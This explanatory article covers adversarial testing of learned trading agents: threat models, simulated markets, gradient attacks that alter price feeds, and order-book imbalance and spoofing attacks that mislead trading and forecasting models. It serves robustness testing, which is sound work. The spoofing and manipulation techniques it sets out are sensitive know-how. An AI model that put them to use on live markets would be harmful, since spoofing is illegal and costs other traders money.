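# Adversarial testing of learned trading agents: building attacks that expose brittle policies

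## Learned trading agents and how a good average can hide a weak policy

A trading agent is a program that decides when to buy and sell a financial asset, such as a share or a cryptocurrency. Older agents follow rules that a programmer wrote. A learned trading agent gets its rule from data, which can be simulated practice, records of past prices, or the text used to train a language model. This rule, called the agent's policy, is usually a neural network that turns what the agent observes at a given moment into an action.

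Adversarial testing means searching for situations in which the policy loses money. Ordinary customers now have a stake in the results. Hammer (2026), in *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot*, reports that the roughly 28 million customers of the US broker Robinhood can build agents on models from OpenAI or Anthropic and let them place orders. Customers approve each trade by default but can switch this off, and under Robinhood's terms they carry all the risk.

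### The agent as a decision process

Researchers usually describe a trading agent as a Markov decision process, in which the agent repeatedly observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. After each action, the market moves to a new state whose probability depends only on the last state and action.

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) attacks agents with a typical design. Each agent's state is a list of 45 numbers. Two are the agent's cash and the number of shares it holds. Forty give the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices in the market, with the quantity on offer at each. The last three are technical indicators, each of which condenses recent prices into a single number. One of them, MACD, compares two moving averages. The agent can buy, hold or sell. Its reward is the change in portfolio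 value from one step to the next, so an agent that holds 10 shares while the price rises from $50 to $50.50 earns a reward of $5.

States can be much smaller. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (2020), Faghan, Piazza and colleagues trained a simple agent that observes the last ten minutes of prices, whether it owns a share, and its current profit or loss. It can own at most one share, and its reward when it sells is the percentage gain minus a commission.

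Training then adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Faghan and colleagues set it at 0.99 for their simple agent. The E matters most here, because it stands for an average. Take a policy that earns $10 on an ordinary day and loses $5,000 on one day in 10,000. Its average is about $9.50 a day, and it beats a policy that earns a steady $9. The disaster costs the first policy about fifty cents a day in the training objective, so training has little reason to remove it.

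### What a large order changes

Much of the agent's state comes from the limit order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller accepts, and the mid price is halfway between them. The bid and ask in the small order book below come from a worked example in *Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010), and the quantities are illustrative.

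| Shares waiting to buy | Price | Shares waiting to sell |
|---:|:---:|:---|
| | $1.55 | 400 |
| | $1.54 | 200 |
| | $1.53 | 300 |
| 200 | $1.50 | |
| 100 | $1.49 | |
| 300 | $1.48 | |

Suppose the mid price is $1.515. If a trader buys 300 shares at once, the order uses up everything on sale at $1.53, the ask rises to $1.54, and the mid price goes to $1.52. If the trader instead posts an order to buy 300 shares at $1.51 and waits, the bid rises to $1.51 and the mid price also goes to $1.52. Either way the mid price moves by half a cent, but the trader has spent $459 in the first case and nothing so far in the second.

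An order can also change the agent's picture of the market without moving the price at all. Many traders watch the queue imbalance, which compares the quantities waiting at the two best prices:

I = (shares at the bid − shares at the ask) / (shares at the bid + shares at the ask).

In the book above, I = (200 − 300)/500 = −0.2, a slight lean towards selling. If a trader adds an order to buy 1,800 shares at $1.50, the imbalance rises to (2,000 − 300)/2,300, or about +0.74. No shares have traded, and the bid and ask haven't changed.

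Using a year of data on ten Nasdaq stocks, Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, found that queue imbalance helps to predict the direction of the next price move. It improved on a model that ignores imbalance by about 50–60% for stocks whose minimum price step is large relative to their price, and by 10–30% for the others. It is therefore reasonable for a policy trained on such data to rely on imbalance, but someone else can then set the signal it relies on.

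Doing so is risky because another trader may fill the large order before its owner cancels it. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, point out that manipulators therefore tend to place such orders deeper in the book. If the 1,800 shares go in at $1.48, the imbalance at the best prices stays at −0.2, but the imbalance summed over all three price levels moves from −0.2 to about +0.45. An agent that reads ten levels sees this change. Placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades is spoofing, which US law forbids, as Byrd (2022) explains in *Learning Not to Spoof*.

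### Three kinds of agent

The agents described so far are reinforcement-learning traders. They learn by trial and error in a simulator or on past data, and they bet on where the price will go.

A market maker instead quotes two prices at once, one at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell, and earns the difference when both orders trade. With quotes of $1.50 and $1.53 for 100 shares, it earns $3 per round trip. It risks a loss when only one order trades. If somebody sells it 100 shares at $1.50 and the price then falls to $1.40, those shares are worth $10 less than it paid, which is more than it earns from three round trips. This happens more often than it would by chance alone, because better-informed traders sell to the market maker when they expect the price to fall (economists call this adverse selection).

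A market maker can also learn by reinforcement. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Spooner and Savani give it a state of only two numbers, the time and its current inventory. It chooses where to centre its two quotes and how far apart to set them. Its reward is the change in the combined market value of its cash and inventory, in some versions with a penalty for holding a large position.

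The newest kind of trading agent runs on a language model. As Wang (2026) describes in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a program writes a prompt containing recent prices, technical indicators and news. The model replies with a list of trades, which the program passes to a broker or a simulator. So the state is the text of the prompt, and the action is a written list of orders. Developers often don't train the model on trading rewards, although some do. Many of these agents also call tools, which are functions that fetch data or place orders.

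Such an agent can fail in more ways than making a bad forecast. *LiveMACE* (2026) followed five language models through about 30 days of live paper trading, which uses real prices but no real money, and scored their skills separately on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for tool use (0.894) but the lowest for collaboration (0.265). Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest score for following rules (0.872) but the lowest for using memory (0.497). A single profit figure would not have shown these differences. The ranking is incomplete because two of the twenty scores are missing.

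### Good averages, rare failures

A profit figure can be misleading even when no one is attacking the agent. Wang ran six language models through 91 simulated trading runs on US stocks. When he repeated a run and changed only the random seed, the two returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In the median run, exposure to the market and to broad styles, such as growth stocks, accounted for 78% of the return, so an agent may look skilled because the market went up. No run showed statistically significant alpha, the part of the return that such exposures don't explain.

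Adversarial testing looks for brittleness, a different problem that remains even when the average is accurate. A brittle policy does well on average but fails badly in situations that an adversary can find and bring about. The adversary is the program or person that chooses inputs, trades or market conditions to make the agent fail, and the victim is the agent under test. A probe is one such test with a stated adversary, budget, environment and success criterion.

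A high average reward can hide a policy that does badly under attack. Ataiefard and Hemmati tested three agents in three simulated markets, first undisturbed and then with a hostile trader present. Of the nine combinations of agent and market, the one with the highest undisturbed reward (0.919, for an agent built by an industrial partner) dropped to −1.094 under attack, the second-worst result of the nine.

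Why not simply run more ordinary tests? Suppose a weakness shows up in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, where an episode is one simulated trading day. The chance of meeting it at least once in 1,000 random episodes is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. More than nine times in ten, the tester sees a clean record. To have a 95% chance of meeting the weakness even once takes about 30,000 episodes. That is some 119 years of trading days, so replaying history will not do it. And the formula assumes that episodes are independent, which real trading days are not.

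Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found this problem in a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing. The typical trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. They also compared 50 versions of the agent, and 36 of them never failed during random testing, so the tester had no grounds for choosing among those 36.

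The researchers recorded which starting conditions made earlier, weaker versions of the agent fail during training, and trained a second network on those records to predict the chance of failure from a given start. The adversary then drew many possible starts, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. In the median case, it needed 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for a simulated racing car. When the time spent training the predictor is included, the humanoid speed-up drops to 61-fold, which still cuts the search from about three days to just over an hour.

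The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways that resemble the failures of its weaker predecessors. If the agent has a wholly new weakness, the predictor has no data from which to anticipate it. Neither test involved a market, either. But in one respect the case for steering is stronger in trading. The figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to an undisturbed market. A rival who has discovered the weakness will trigger it about as often as the rival can afford to, so the original frequency is then of little use to the agent's owner.

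### What games can teach about markets

Much of the best evidence on brittle policies comes from agents that play games, above all Go, where researchers have trained opponents to beat superhuman programs. Games suit this work because the rules are exact, the winner is clear, and a tester can replay a position as often as needed. Game-playing agents also learn by largely the same methods as trading agents. Faghan and colleagues started their study of trading agents from weaknesses that others had already demonstrated in video games and robotics.

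The vocabulary also comes from games. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by switching alone.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how these ideas relate to brittleness. At equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, this player breaks even on average, as a perfect player would, so the score won't reveal the flaw however many games they play. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. Exploitability, a measure of how far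 a policy is from safe, builds on this gap.

Spooner and Savani applied the idea to market making. In their game, the adversary stands in for all other traders, sets market conditions within fixed limits, and gains whatever the market maker loses. A market maker that plays an equilibrium strategy is then safe from any adversary within those limits. They could not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium over many steps, so they checked by computing best responses to the trained strategies and reported that training came reasonably close.

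Trading between two participants in a real market is often not zero-sum. Gould and colleagues describe how a patient trader who waits for a good price and an impatient one who pays for speed can both benefit from trading with each other. The gains and losses in an attack do not balance either. Ataiefard and Hemmati liken stock trading to a zero-sum game, but their adversary lost between 14% and 43% of its own portfolio while harming the victim, and only 10–18% of the victim's losses came from trades between the two. The rest presumably went to other traders or was profit that the victim never made.

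The effects also varied across traders in Byrd's simulated market. Spoofing hurt the fast traders that read the order book and indirectly helped slower traders that ignore it, probably because the fast traders could no longer exploit the slower ones.

An adversary in a market can therefore ruin a victim without making a profit, whereas in Go an adversary does well only by beating the victim. A tester of trading agents has to decide whether the adversary must make a profit or may lose money to cause harm, because an adversary that may lose money can expose weaknesses that a profit-seeking one would not exploit.

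## Setting up the test: the adversary's powers and the simulated market

Before building an attack, the tester writes down what the adversary may know, change and spend, which security researchers call a threat model. An adversary that can rewrite the price feed at will can make almost any agent buy at a terrible price, so the threat model must set limits. If they are too tight, however, a brittle policy passes the test. The tester must also choose a simulated market, and some attacks are impossible in some simulators.

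### What the adversary knows

A white-box adversary has the victim's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, so it can calculate which small change to the input would most change the victim's action. Faghan and colleagues gave their adversary this access. A black-box adversary sees only how the victim behaves from outside. A gray-box adversary also sees some of the victim's outputs, such as a record of its actions or the score the network assigns to each possible action.

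Papers use these labels inconsistently. Ataiefard and Hemmati call their attack gray-box, although their adversary only trades in the same market as the victim. A good specification therefore lists exactly what the adversary sees.

Secrecy also gives a policy only limited protection, because an adversary that watches the victim in enough situations can train a copy to imitate it, work out a white-box attack on the copy, and then try that attack on the original. Patel (2021), in *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm*, describes this risk for FLEXIMAREX, a prototype market where households and energy companies trade promises to change their electricity use. Customers would rent learned trading agents by subscription, so a dishonest customer could feed an agent many inputs, record its outputs and train a rival agent on them. Patel doesn't test the attack or estimate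 how many queries a good copy would take.

Owners testing their own agent should usually start with white-box access. A white-box adversary can do everything a black-box one can, so a thorough white-box search that finds nothing is more reassuring. But the tester cannot always get the weights. Faghan and colleagues note that firms may restrict access to proprietary models even for their own validation staff.

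### Where the adversary can reach the agent

Faghan and colleagues also mapped where an adversary can interfere with a running trading agent. A program cleans exchange data, market indicators and social media signals and combines them into the agent's state. An adversary who gets between these sources and the agent can replace a true observation with a false one (a man-in-the-middle attack) or flood the connection so that data arrive late (a denial-of-service attack). The reward is harder to reach because it usually depends on bank accounts or portfolios inside the firm.

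One indication of how realistic such a break-in is comes from an industry review, cited by Faghan and colleagues, in which 64% of the trading applications examined used unencrypted channels for logins and trading data. The review covered consumer platforms and is now at least six years old, so it is weak evidence about professional trading desks today.

The point of contact also determines how many agents an attack affects. In Patel's energy market, an adversary who tampers with one household's control unit can stop its agent from selling power, let the battery fill, and demand a ransom. Tampering with the marketplace's data exposes every agent that reads it. Patel adds points of contact that exist before an agent goes live, including public software libraries, the simulator used for training, and the data used for later retraining.

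An adversary can change the order book without breaking into the data feed. Anyone with a trading account can post an order for 1,800 shares, and the exchange will report it accurately. Encryption and data checks do not help because the data are true. Forged data and real orders are worth testing separately because the remedies differ. The owner can secure the feed if forged data defeat the agent, but has to change the policy if real orders do.

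### What the adversary may spend

For an attack on the data, the budget limits how far each number may move and how often. If xᵢ is the true value of feature i and xᵢ′ the altered value, the usual rule is

|xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, on at most k of the T time steps.

For one of their attacks on their simple agent, Faghan and colleagues raised ε from 0.0001 to 0.001 of the opening price, which is at most five cents on a $50 share. They attacked at 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the steps. Their second agent's inputs included hourly returns of a fraction of a percent and a technical indicator that runs from 0 to 100. Each feature needs its own limit, because a change of 0.5 that is hardly noticeable in the indicator would be absurdly large in the returns.

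The altered data must also be consistent. Faghan and colleagues kept each minute's closing price between that minute's high and low. For order books, *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new market simulator, lists the conditions for a valid snapshot: bid prices fall from one level to the next, ask prices rise, the best bid is below the best ask, and no quantity is negative. A forged book that breaks one of these rules would fail a one-line check, so the tester would learn nothing about the policy from it.

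When the adversary trades, its budget consists of capital, order size, the number of messages it may send, and its share of the market's volume, which is easy to overlook. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) measured how simulated prices respond to a trader that accounted for about 70% of all volume over five minutes. That share is fine for studying a simulator, but an adversary that large could move prices enough to harm almost any agent. The tester also has to say how much the adversary may lose, because Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary lost money while harming its target.

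The specification should also limit how much the adversary can practice, and should state this search budget separately from the attack budget. An adversary might need 100,000 simulated days to discover an attack that takes ten seconds to carry out. A real rival could get that much practice only with a good copy of the victim and a good simulator.

### Four kinds of test market

If the adversary only alters the data feed and the victim trades in small amounts, recorded prices are often good enough. If the adversary places orders, the tester needs a reactive simulator, in which prices and other traders respond to each order. The main types of reactive simulator differ in what generates the next order.

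| Test market | Source of the next order | What it cannot show |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Replayed history | The historical record | How other traders would have responded |
| Agent-based simulator | Programmed traders | How the real mix of traders behaves |
| Equation-based model | Random draws from a formula | Anything the formula leaves out |
| Generative model | A network trained on past orders | Dependable responses to unfamiliar situations |

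**Replayed history.** In a live market, other traders adjust when they see a large purchase raise the ask, but in a replay, as Coletta and colleagues point out, the next recorded order arrives unchanged.

Steady buying pushed the price up further in a replay of recorded orders than in LOBGAN, a generative simulator, because nobody in the replay replaced the sell orders that the buyer had used up. Once the buying stopped, the recorded orders quickly brought the price back to its historical level. A large buy order that waited in the book barely moved the replayed price. A tester who tries a spoofing attack on replayed data could therefore conclude that it does nothing to the market, when the replay had no way to show an effect.

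**Agent-based simulators.** ABIDES, a widely used open-source simulator, contains an exchange and a population of trading programs that communicate through delayed messages. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with 100 traders. Fifty trade on a rough estimate of the share's true value and ignore the order book, 25 study recent orders to estimate which prices others will accept, 24 follow price trends, and one is a market maker. Only some of these traders can be fooled by a misleading order, so how strong a spoofing attack appears depends partly on how many such traders the tester includes.

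To choose such numbers sensibly, researchers calibrate the simulator, which means adjusting it until its output resembles real data. From the running time reported for one common method, Zhong and colleagues estimate that calibrating one stock for one trading day takes about 155 hours on a 40-core machine. At that rate, calibrating the more than 2,000 stocks on the Shenzhen exchange for one day would take about 35 years.

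The EvoMarket simulator calibrates as it runs. It compares the simulated order book with the historical one, treats the difference as missing orders, and adds orders to close the gap. A one-hour test took about 12 seconds and left about a tenth of the error of a conventional search that ran 300 times longer. If this correction stays on while the adversary trades, it may remove the effect of the attack along with the calibration error, so a tester should check for this before relying on a result.

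Other recent simulators mostly aim for speed. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) uses graphics processors to train many high-frequency trading agents together, so it suits tests where the adversary also learns. *KineticSim* (2026) uses graphics processors to simulate large populations of traders, but it doesn't yet support the continuous order matching used by ordinary stock exchanges.

Small design choices in a simulated market can determine which attacks a tester can try. In the simulated exchange of *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026), a cancellation removes a random waiting order from the chosen side of the book. This keeps the engine simple for the study's purpose, but an adversary could not withdraw its own order. In one market in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), the flow of new orders depends on the imbalance of the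 book. An adversary that posts large orders will influence that market because the designers built in that response, so the attack's success there is weak evidence that it would work on a real exchange.

**Equation-based models** replace the crowd of traders with a few formulas. In a simple version, the price moves at random around a trend, and a market maker's quote is less likely to trade the further it is from the mid price. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) adds bursts of orders, and spreads and trends that change over time. It also compares its trained market maker with a mathematically derived optimal strategy, a benchmark that no real market provides. Equation-based models run fast and suit tests of market conditions, as in Spooner and Savani's game, but a model without a queue of waiting orders can't be used to test spoofing.

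**Generative models.** LOBGAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other on historical orders. The generator produces the next order from random numbers and a summary of the recent market, including the order-book imbalance, the gap between bid and ask, and recent returns. The other network learns to distinguish generated orders from real ones, while the generator learns to produce orders that the other network misclassifies as real. Because the summary includes the effects of the adversary's orders, the simulated market reacts to them. It may not react as real traders would, especially when the adversary creates a situation that never occurred in the training data.

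### How realistic is the simulator?

Researchers usually check a simulator against statistical regularities that recur across real markets, known as stylized facts. Many of these concern returns, defined as

rₜ = ln(mₜ₊Δ) − ln(mₜ),

where m is the mid price and Δ a fixed interval such as one minute. Extreme returns are more common than a bell curve would predict. Over intervals longer than about 20 minutes, one return says almost nothing about the next. The size of price moves is more predictable than their direction, since turbulent periods cluster together. In symbols, the correlation between rₜ² and rₜ₊τ² stays positive for several days. Other regularities concern trading activity, which in most stock markets is highest just after the open and just before the close.

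In *Get Real*, Vyetrenko and colleagues compared real US stock data with two ABIDES set-ups of 100 traders each, one with a mixed population and one in which every trader ignored the order book. Both reproduced the frequent extreme returns seen in real data, and the mixed population came closer to the real data. Neither matched the near-zero correlation between successive 30-minute returns. The mixed population also traded least at the open and the close, when real trading is heaviest, so an attack timed for the first minutes of the day would face unrealistic conditions in this simulator.

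Coletta and colleagues point out that replayed historical data passes all these checks perfectly, because it is real, but cannot react to anything. They use the term "realism in isolation" for the quality these checks measure. An adversarial test also needs interactive realism, meaning that the market responds plausibly when an outsider trades.

One way to measure the response is to run the simulator many times from the same starting points, with and without a large order, and compare the average mid price:

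impact after time l = E[mₜ₊ₗ | order] − E[mₜ₊ₗ | no order].

Studies of real markets suggest that impact grows roughly with the square root of the volume traded, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. The move then fades to about two-thirds of its peak. LOBGAN reproduced the general shape, but large waiting orders moved its simulated price more than orders that traded immediately. Its testers did not expect this and traced it partly to the generator's heavy reliance on order-book imbalance.

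### When the adversary beats the simulator

Coletta and colleagues exploited that reliance by programming a trader to keep a buy order for 200 shares just below the best bid and a much smaller sell order just above the best ask. The imbalance led the generator to produce more buying, and the price rose while the trader accumulated shares. After ten minutes, the trader sold them all at a profit.

A second trick exploited how LOBGAN prices orders. The generator places each new order at a chosen distance from the current best price on its side of the book. Suppose the best ask is $101 and a trader posts a small sell order at $99. Sell orders that would have appeared at $101 or above now appear $2 lower. The trader, who has also sold a larger quantity, gains as the price falls.

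A learning agent can find these faults on its own. The researchers trained a simple market maker that observed only its inventory and the gap between bid and ask, and it learned a mixture of the imbalance trick and a crude quoting strategy that was also suspiciously profitable. An adversary trained to harm a victim may also learn to exploit the simulator's faults, and the victim then loses money for a reason that doesn't exist in a real market.

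A tester can guard against this by first running the adversary without the victim. If it earns steady profits from the background traders alone, the simulator is probably flawed. Repeating the attack in a second kind of simulator also helps, since two designs are unlikely to share the same flaw. Repairing the simulator may only partly solve the problem. When Coletta and colleagues gave LOBGAN a fuller summary of the market, the exploits they retested became less profitable but still worked.

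They also recommend that a simulator err on the side of making profits too hard to earn. This is sensible when testing whether a strategy makes money, but it can backfire in adversarial testing. If the adversary has to make a profit, an overly harsh market will stop attacks that might work in reality, and the victim will look safer than it is.

### Why the tests stay in simulation, and what EU rules require

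Spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, is illegal in the United States and in the European Union, where the Market Abuse Regulation bans it as market manipulation. Testing a spoofing adversary on a live exchange would break the law, whatever the test's purpose, and could cost other traders money.

It is not always obvious whether an attack counts as manipulation. Coletta and colleagues say their attacks on LOBGAN did not, because every order had a reasonable chance of trading and they never cancelled one just to avoid a trade. But the imbalance strategy was designed to push the price up, and a regulator might well reject it in a live market.

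EU firms must test their trading algorithms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the main requirements. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must have methods to ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and continues to work in stressed markets. The firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. It must also set limits on prices, order sizes and positions in advance, and be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. Most of the testing rules don't apply to algorithms that only suggest trades for people to carry out by hand.

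The firm must also run stress tests every year. It checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume from the previous six months. These load tests show whether the systems keep running, but they are little help in judging whether the policy makes good decisions. In the small order book from the previous section, a single large order was enough to reverse the imbalance. Such an order could mislead the policy even if the system can process four million messages without a delay.

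The more general duty to prevent unintended behaviour could well cover adversarial testing, but the regulation does not specify how firms should search for it. Newer guidance adds little more. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises EU financial markets, published a non-binding briefing for national regulators, partly because supervisors had applied the rules differently (ESMA, 2026).

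ESMA's briefing mentions stress tests, scenario analysis and tests of whether an algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems, none of which requires an opponent that adapts to the algorithm. ESMA considers it good practice to test again after certain changes, including the retraining of a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and its contract with the supplier should give it access to the test records. That gives the buyer some leverage to ask for more than black-box access.

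Testers can also use the rules to set the adversary's budgets. EU firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. A tester can apply similar limits to the adversary to model a rival that obeys the law. If the rival is willing to break the law, the tester can keep the limits on size and allow deceptive orders.

### A complete specification

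The example below describes one probe for a simple order-book trader. The numbers are illustrative and assume a share price of about $50.

| Item | Choice |
|:---|:---|
| Victim | Reads the ten best prices and quantities on each side, its cash and its position. Each second it buys 100 shares, sells 100 or holds, and it owns at most 1,000. Its weights stay fixed during the test. |
| Question | Can a trader make the victim lose money by changing the order-book imbalance? |
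| Knowledge | Gray-box: the adversary sees the public order book and a label on each of the victim's orders, but not the weights. |
| Point of contact | The order book only. The adversary cannot alter or delay data. |
| Capital and losses | $100,000 in capital, with a maximum loss of $2,000 per episode. |
| Order limits | At most 500 shares per order, 1,000 shares waiting at once, 60 messages a minute, and 10% of traded volume in any five minutes. |
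| Time | Episodes last 30 minutes, or 1,800 steps. The adversary may act on at most 300 of them. |
| Search budget | 20,000 practice episodes. |
| Market | An agent-based simulator with one stock and the mixed population of 100 traders from *Get Real*. Any trader can fill the adversary's orders. |
| Simulator checks | Compare returns, volumes and price impact with real data. Run the adversary without the victim and look for steady profits. |
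| Comparison | 1,000 new episodes, each run twice from the same random seed: once with the adversary and once with a trader that places random orders within the same limits. |
| Success | The victim earns on average at least $500 less with the adversary than with the random trader, and a clear loss also appears in a generative simulator. |
| Legal limit | Simulation only, because the adversary may place orders that it intends to cancel. |

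Any extra trading can hurt the victim a little, so the test includes a random trader to measure how much of the damage comes from choosing the right orders. The threshold of $500 is 1% of the victim's largest possible position. The labels give the adversary more information than most real rivals would have, since public order data usually do not show who placed an order.

If the victim withstands the probe, the tester can give the adversary the victim's weights and repeat the probe with everything else unchanged. If the victim fails only then, its robustness depended on keeping the weights secret, and a rival could remove that protection by training a good enough copy.

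## Altering the data the agent sees

An observation attack changes the data the victim agent sees. An adversary who has the victim's weights can calculate a harmful change instead of searching for one at random.

### Calculating a harmful change

A trading network typically scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score. The gradient of a score with respect to the inputs gives, for each input, how fast the score rises as that input rises. An adversary uses this gradient to change the inputs so that the network's output gets worse, while keeping the weights fixed. Developers use similar gradients in training to adjust the weights and improve the output.

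The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, a)).

Here x is the true input, a is the action the victim would take on it, and L is a loss that grows as the network's preference for a weakens. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so each number in x moves up or down by ε, the largest change allowed. The tester then feeds x′ to the victim and checks whether the action has changed.

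Take a victim with three inputs that buys when the score

s = 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃

is positive and sells when it is negative. Suppose s is now 0.04, so the victim is about to buy. The gradient of s is just the three weights. To push s down, the adversary lowers x₁ and x₃ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which gives

s′ = 0.04 − ε(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.04 − 1.6ε.

The score reaches zero at ε = 0.04/1.6 = 0.025, and the victim sells if the change is any larger. If the adversary had chosen each direction at random, only one of the eight possible combinations would have brought the score to zero at that ε.

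The advantage of calculated changes over random ones grows with the number of inputs. With n inputs of equal weight w, a calculated change of size ε to each input shifts the score by nwε, while changes with random signs mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about √n·wε. For 40 order-book numbers, the calculated change is therefore about six times as strong as noise of the same size, so a model that performs well on noisy data can still be easy to attack.

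In a real network, the gradient changes with the inputs, so a single step may fail. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the output, which takes more computing time.

### What market data allow

FGSM treats the inputs as unrelated numbers, but the values in market data depend on one another. Suppose a share's highest price within one minute is $50.06 and its lowest is $49.98. If the attack lowers the high by five cents and raises the low by five cents, the high becomes $50.01, which is impossible because it is below the new low of $50.03.

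Technical indicators restrict the adversary further because they all come from the same prices. In the example above, let x₁ be the latest return and let x₂ and x₃ be indicators. Suppose that any change in the last price that lowers x₁ by d also lowers x₂ by 0.6d and x₃ by 0.4d. The score then falls by

d(0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.62d,

so the adversary needs d = 0.04/0.62, or about 0.065, to reach zero. That is 2.6 times the change that worked when the inputs could move separately. With a limit of 0.025, the victim still buys.

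A tester can keep the indicators consistent with the prices by altering the raw prices, recomputing every indicator, and taking the gradient through the whole calculation. Faghan and colleagues instead separately altered the three inputs to their agent, which was built on TensorTrade, an open-source trading framework: the hourly return, the MACD indicator, and the relative strength index (RSI), which compares recent gains with recent losses. In one attack that turned a buy into a sell, the latest return went from −0.05% to −0.63% while both indicators rose. A lower last price would have pushed both indicators down, so no real price series could have produced these inputs.

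### Attacks on agents that choose trades

Both victims in that study are deep Q-networks that choose trades themselves, by estimating the future reward of each action and taking the action with the highest estimate. The simpler one traded on one-minute Russian share prices from 2015 and 2016. At each attacked step, the adversary altered only the latest minute's high, low and closing prices, then corrected any impossible values.

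| Share of steps attacked | Actions changed by FGSM | Actions changed by Carlini–Wagner |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 280 of 286 (98%) | 166 of 329 (50%) |
| 10% | 3,173 of 3,349 (95%) | 1,265 of 3,016 (42%) |
| 50% | 12,489 of 15,818 (79%) | 6,621 of 15,979 (41%) |
| 100% | 21,001 of 31,779 (66%) | 13,063 of 31,779 (41%) |

Some of these changes were tiny. For a share that opens at $50, one successful FGSM attack would amount to lowering the minute's high from 21.8 to 20.5 cents above the opening price and raising the close from 14.5 to 16 cents above it.

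FGSM succeeded less often as attacks became more frequent. A likely reason is that a successfully altered minute stays in the agent's ten-minute window, so a frequent attacker often alters data that are already distorted.

The Carlini–Wagner attack is usually the stronger of the two, but here it did worse. To save computing time, the researchers ran it for only 100 iterations. They also corrected impossible values afterwards, which can undo part of an attack. Its changes weren't always small either. In one case, it reduced a rise equivalent to 35 cents on a $50 share to one cent. The 41% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of what a more careful version would achieve.

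Forcing the agent to take a particular action was harder than simply changing its action. When Faghan and colleagues targeted the action the agent rated worst, FGSM succeeded in 15,779 of 31,779 attempts and Carlini–Wagner in only 1,000.

The TensorTrade agent started with $10,000 and 10 bitcoin and had 181 possible actions, which combined buying or selling with different trade sizes and exit rules. For this agent, an attack counted as a success only if it changed the type of action, for example from buying to waiting. FGSM succeeded in 6 of 242 attempts and Carlini–Wagner in 6 of 246, even though some of the changes to the data were large. One successful attack changed an hourly return in the agent's input from −0.02% to roughly −3%.

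These low counts don't show the agent is robust, because the researchers chose by hand how far each input could move and had to weaken the Carlini–Wagner attack, as the agent's inputs were not on a common scale. The counts also leave out attacks that changed only the size of a trade. The agent's total reward, based on risk-adjusted returns, did not reliably track its net worth under attack, so a tester should record both.

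### Attacks on forecasting models, priced in orders

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020), the victims only forecast prices and never choose a trade. Each reads one minute of order-book data and predicts whether the price will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The "price" here is a size-weighted average:

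SWA = Σ(price × shares) / Σ(shares),

taken over the ten best buying and ten best selling prices.

The small order book from the first section holds 1,500 shares with an SWA of $1.52. If a trader adds an order to buy 1,800 shares at $1.48, the SWA drops to about $1.498, although nobody has traded. The large buy order makes the price appear to fall because it adds weight to the lower half of the book.

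The adversary could only add whole shares at the twenty prices in the model's input. An added order stayed in the book until the next recorded trade at its price, when the simulation treated it as filled. Goldblum and colleagues made this process differentiable, so they could compute the gradient of the forecast with respect to each order. The attack used these gradients to adjust the orders step by step until the forecast was wrong or the orders required more than $100,000 in capital.

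The researchers compared this attack with random orders worth more than $2 million. The feedforward network in the table below processes the whole minute at once, while the LSTM processes it in sequence, retaining information from earlier steps. Changes are in percentage points.

| Stock and model | Accuracy on true data | Change with random orders | Change with calculated orders | Average capital for calculated orders |
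|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford, feedforward | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
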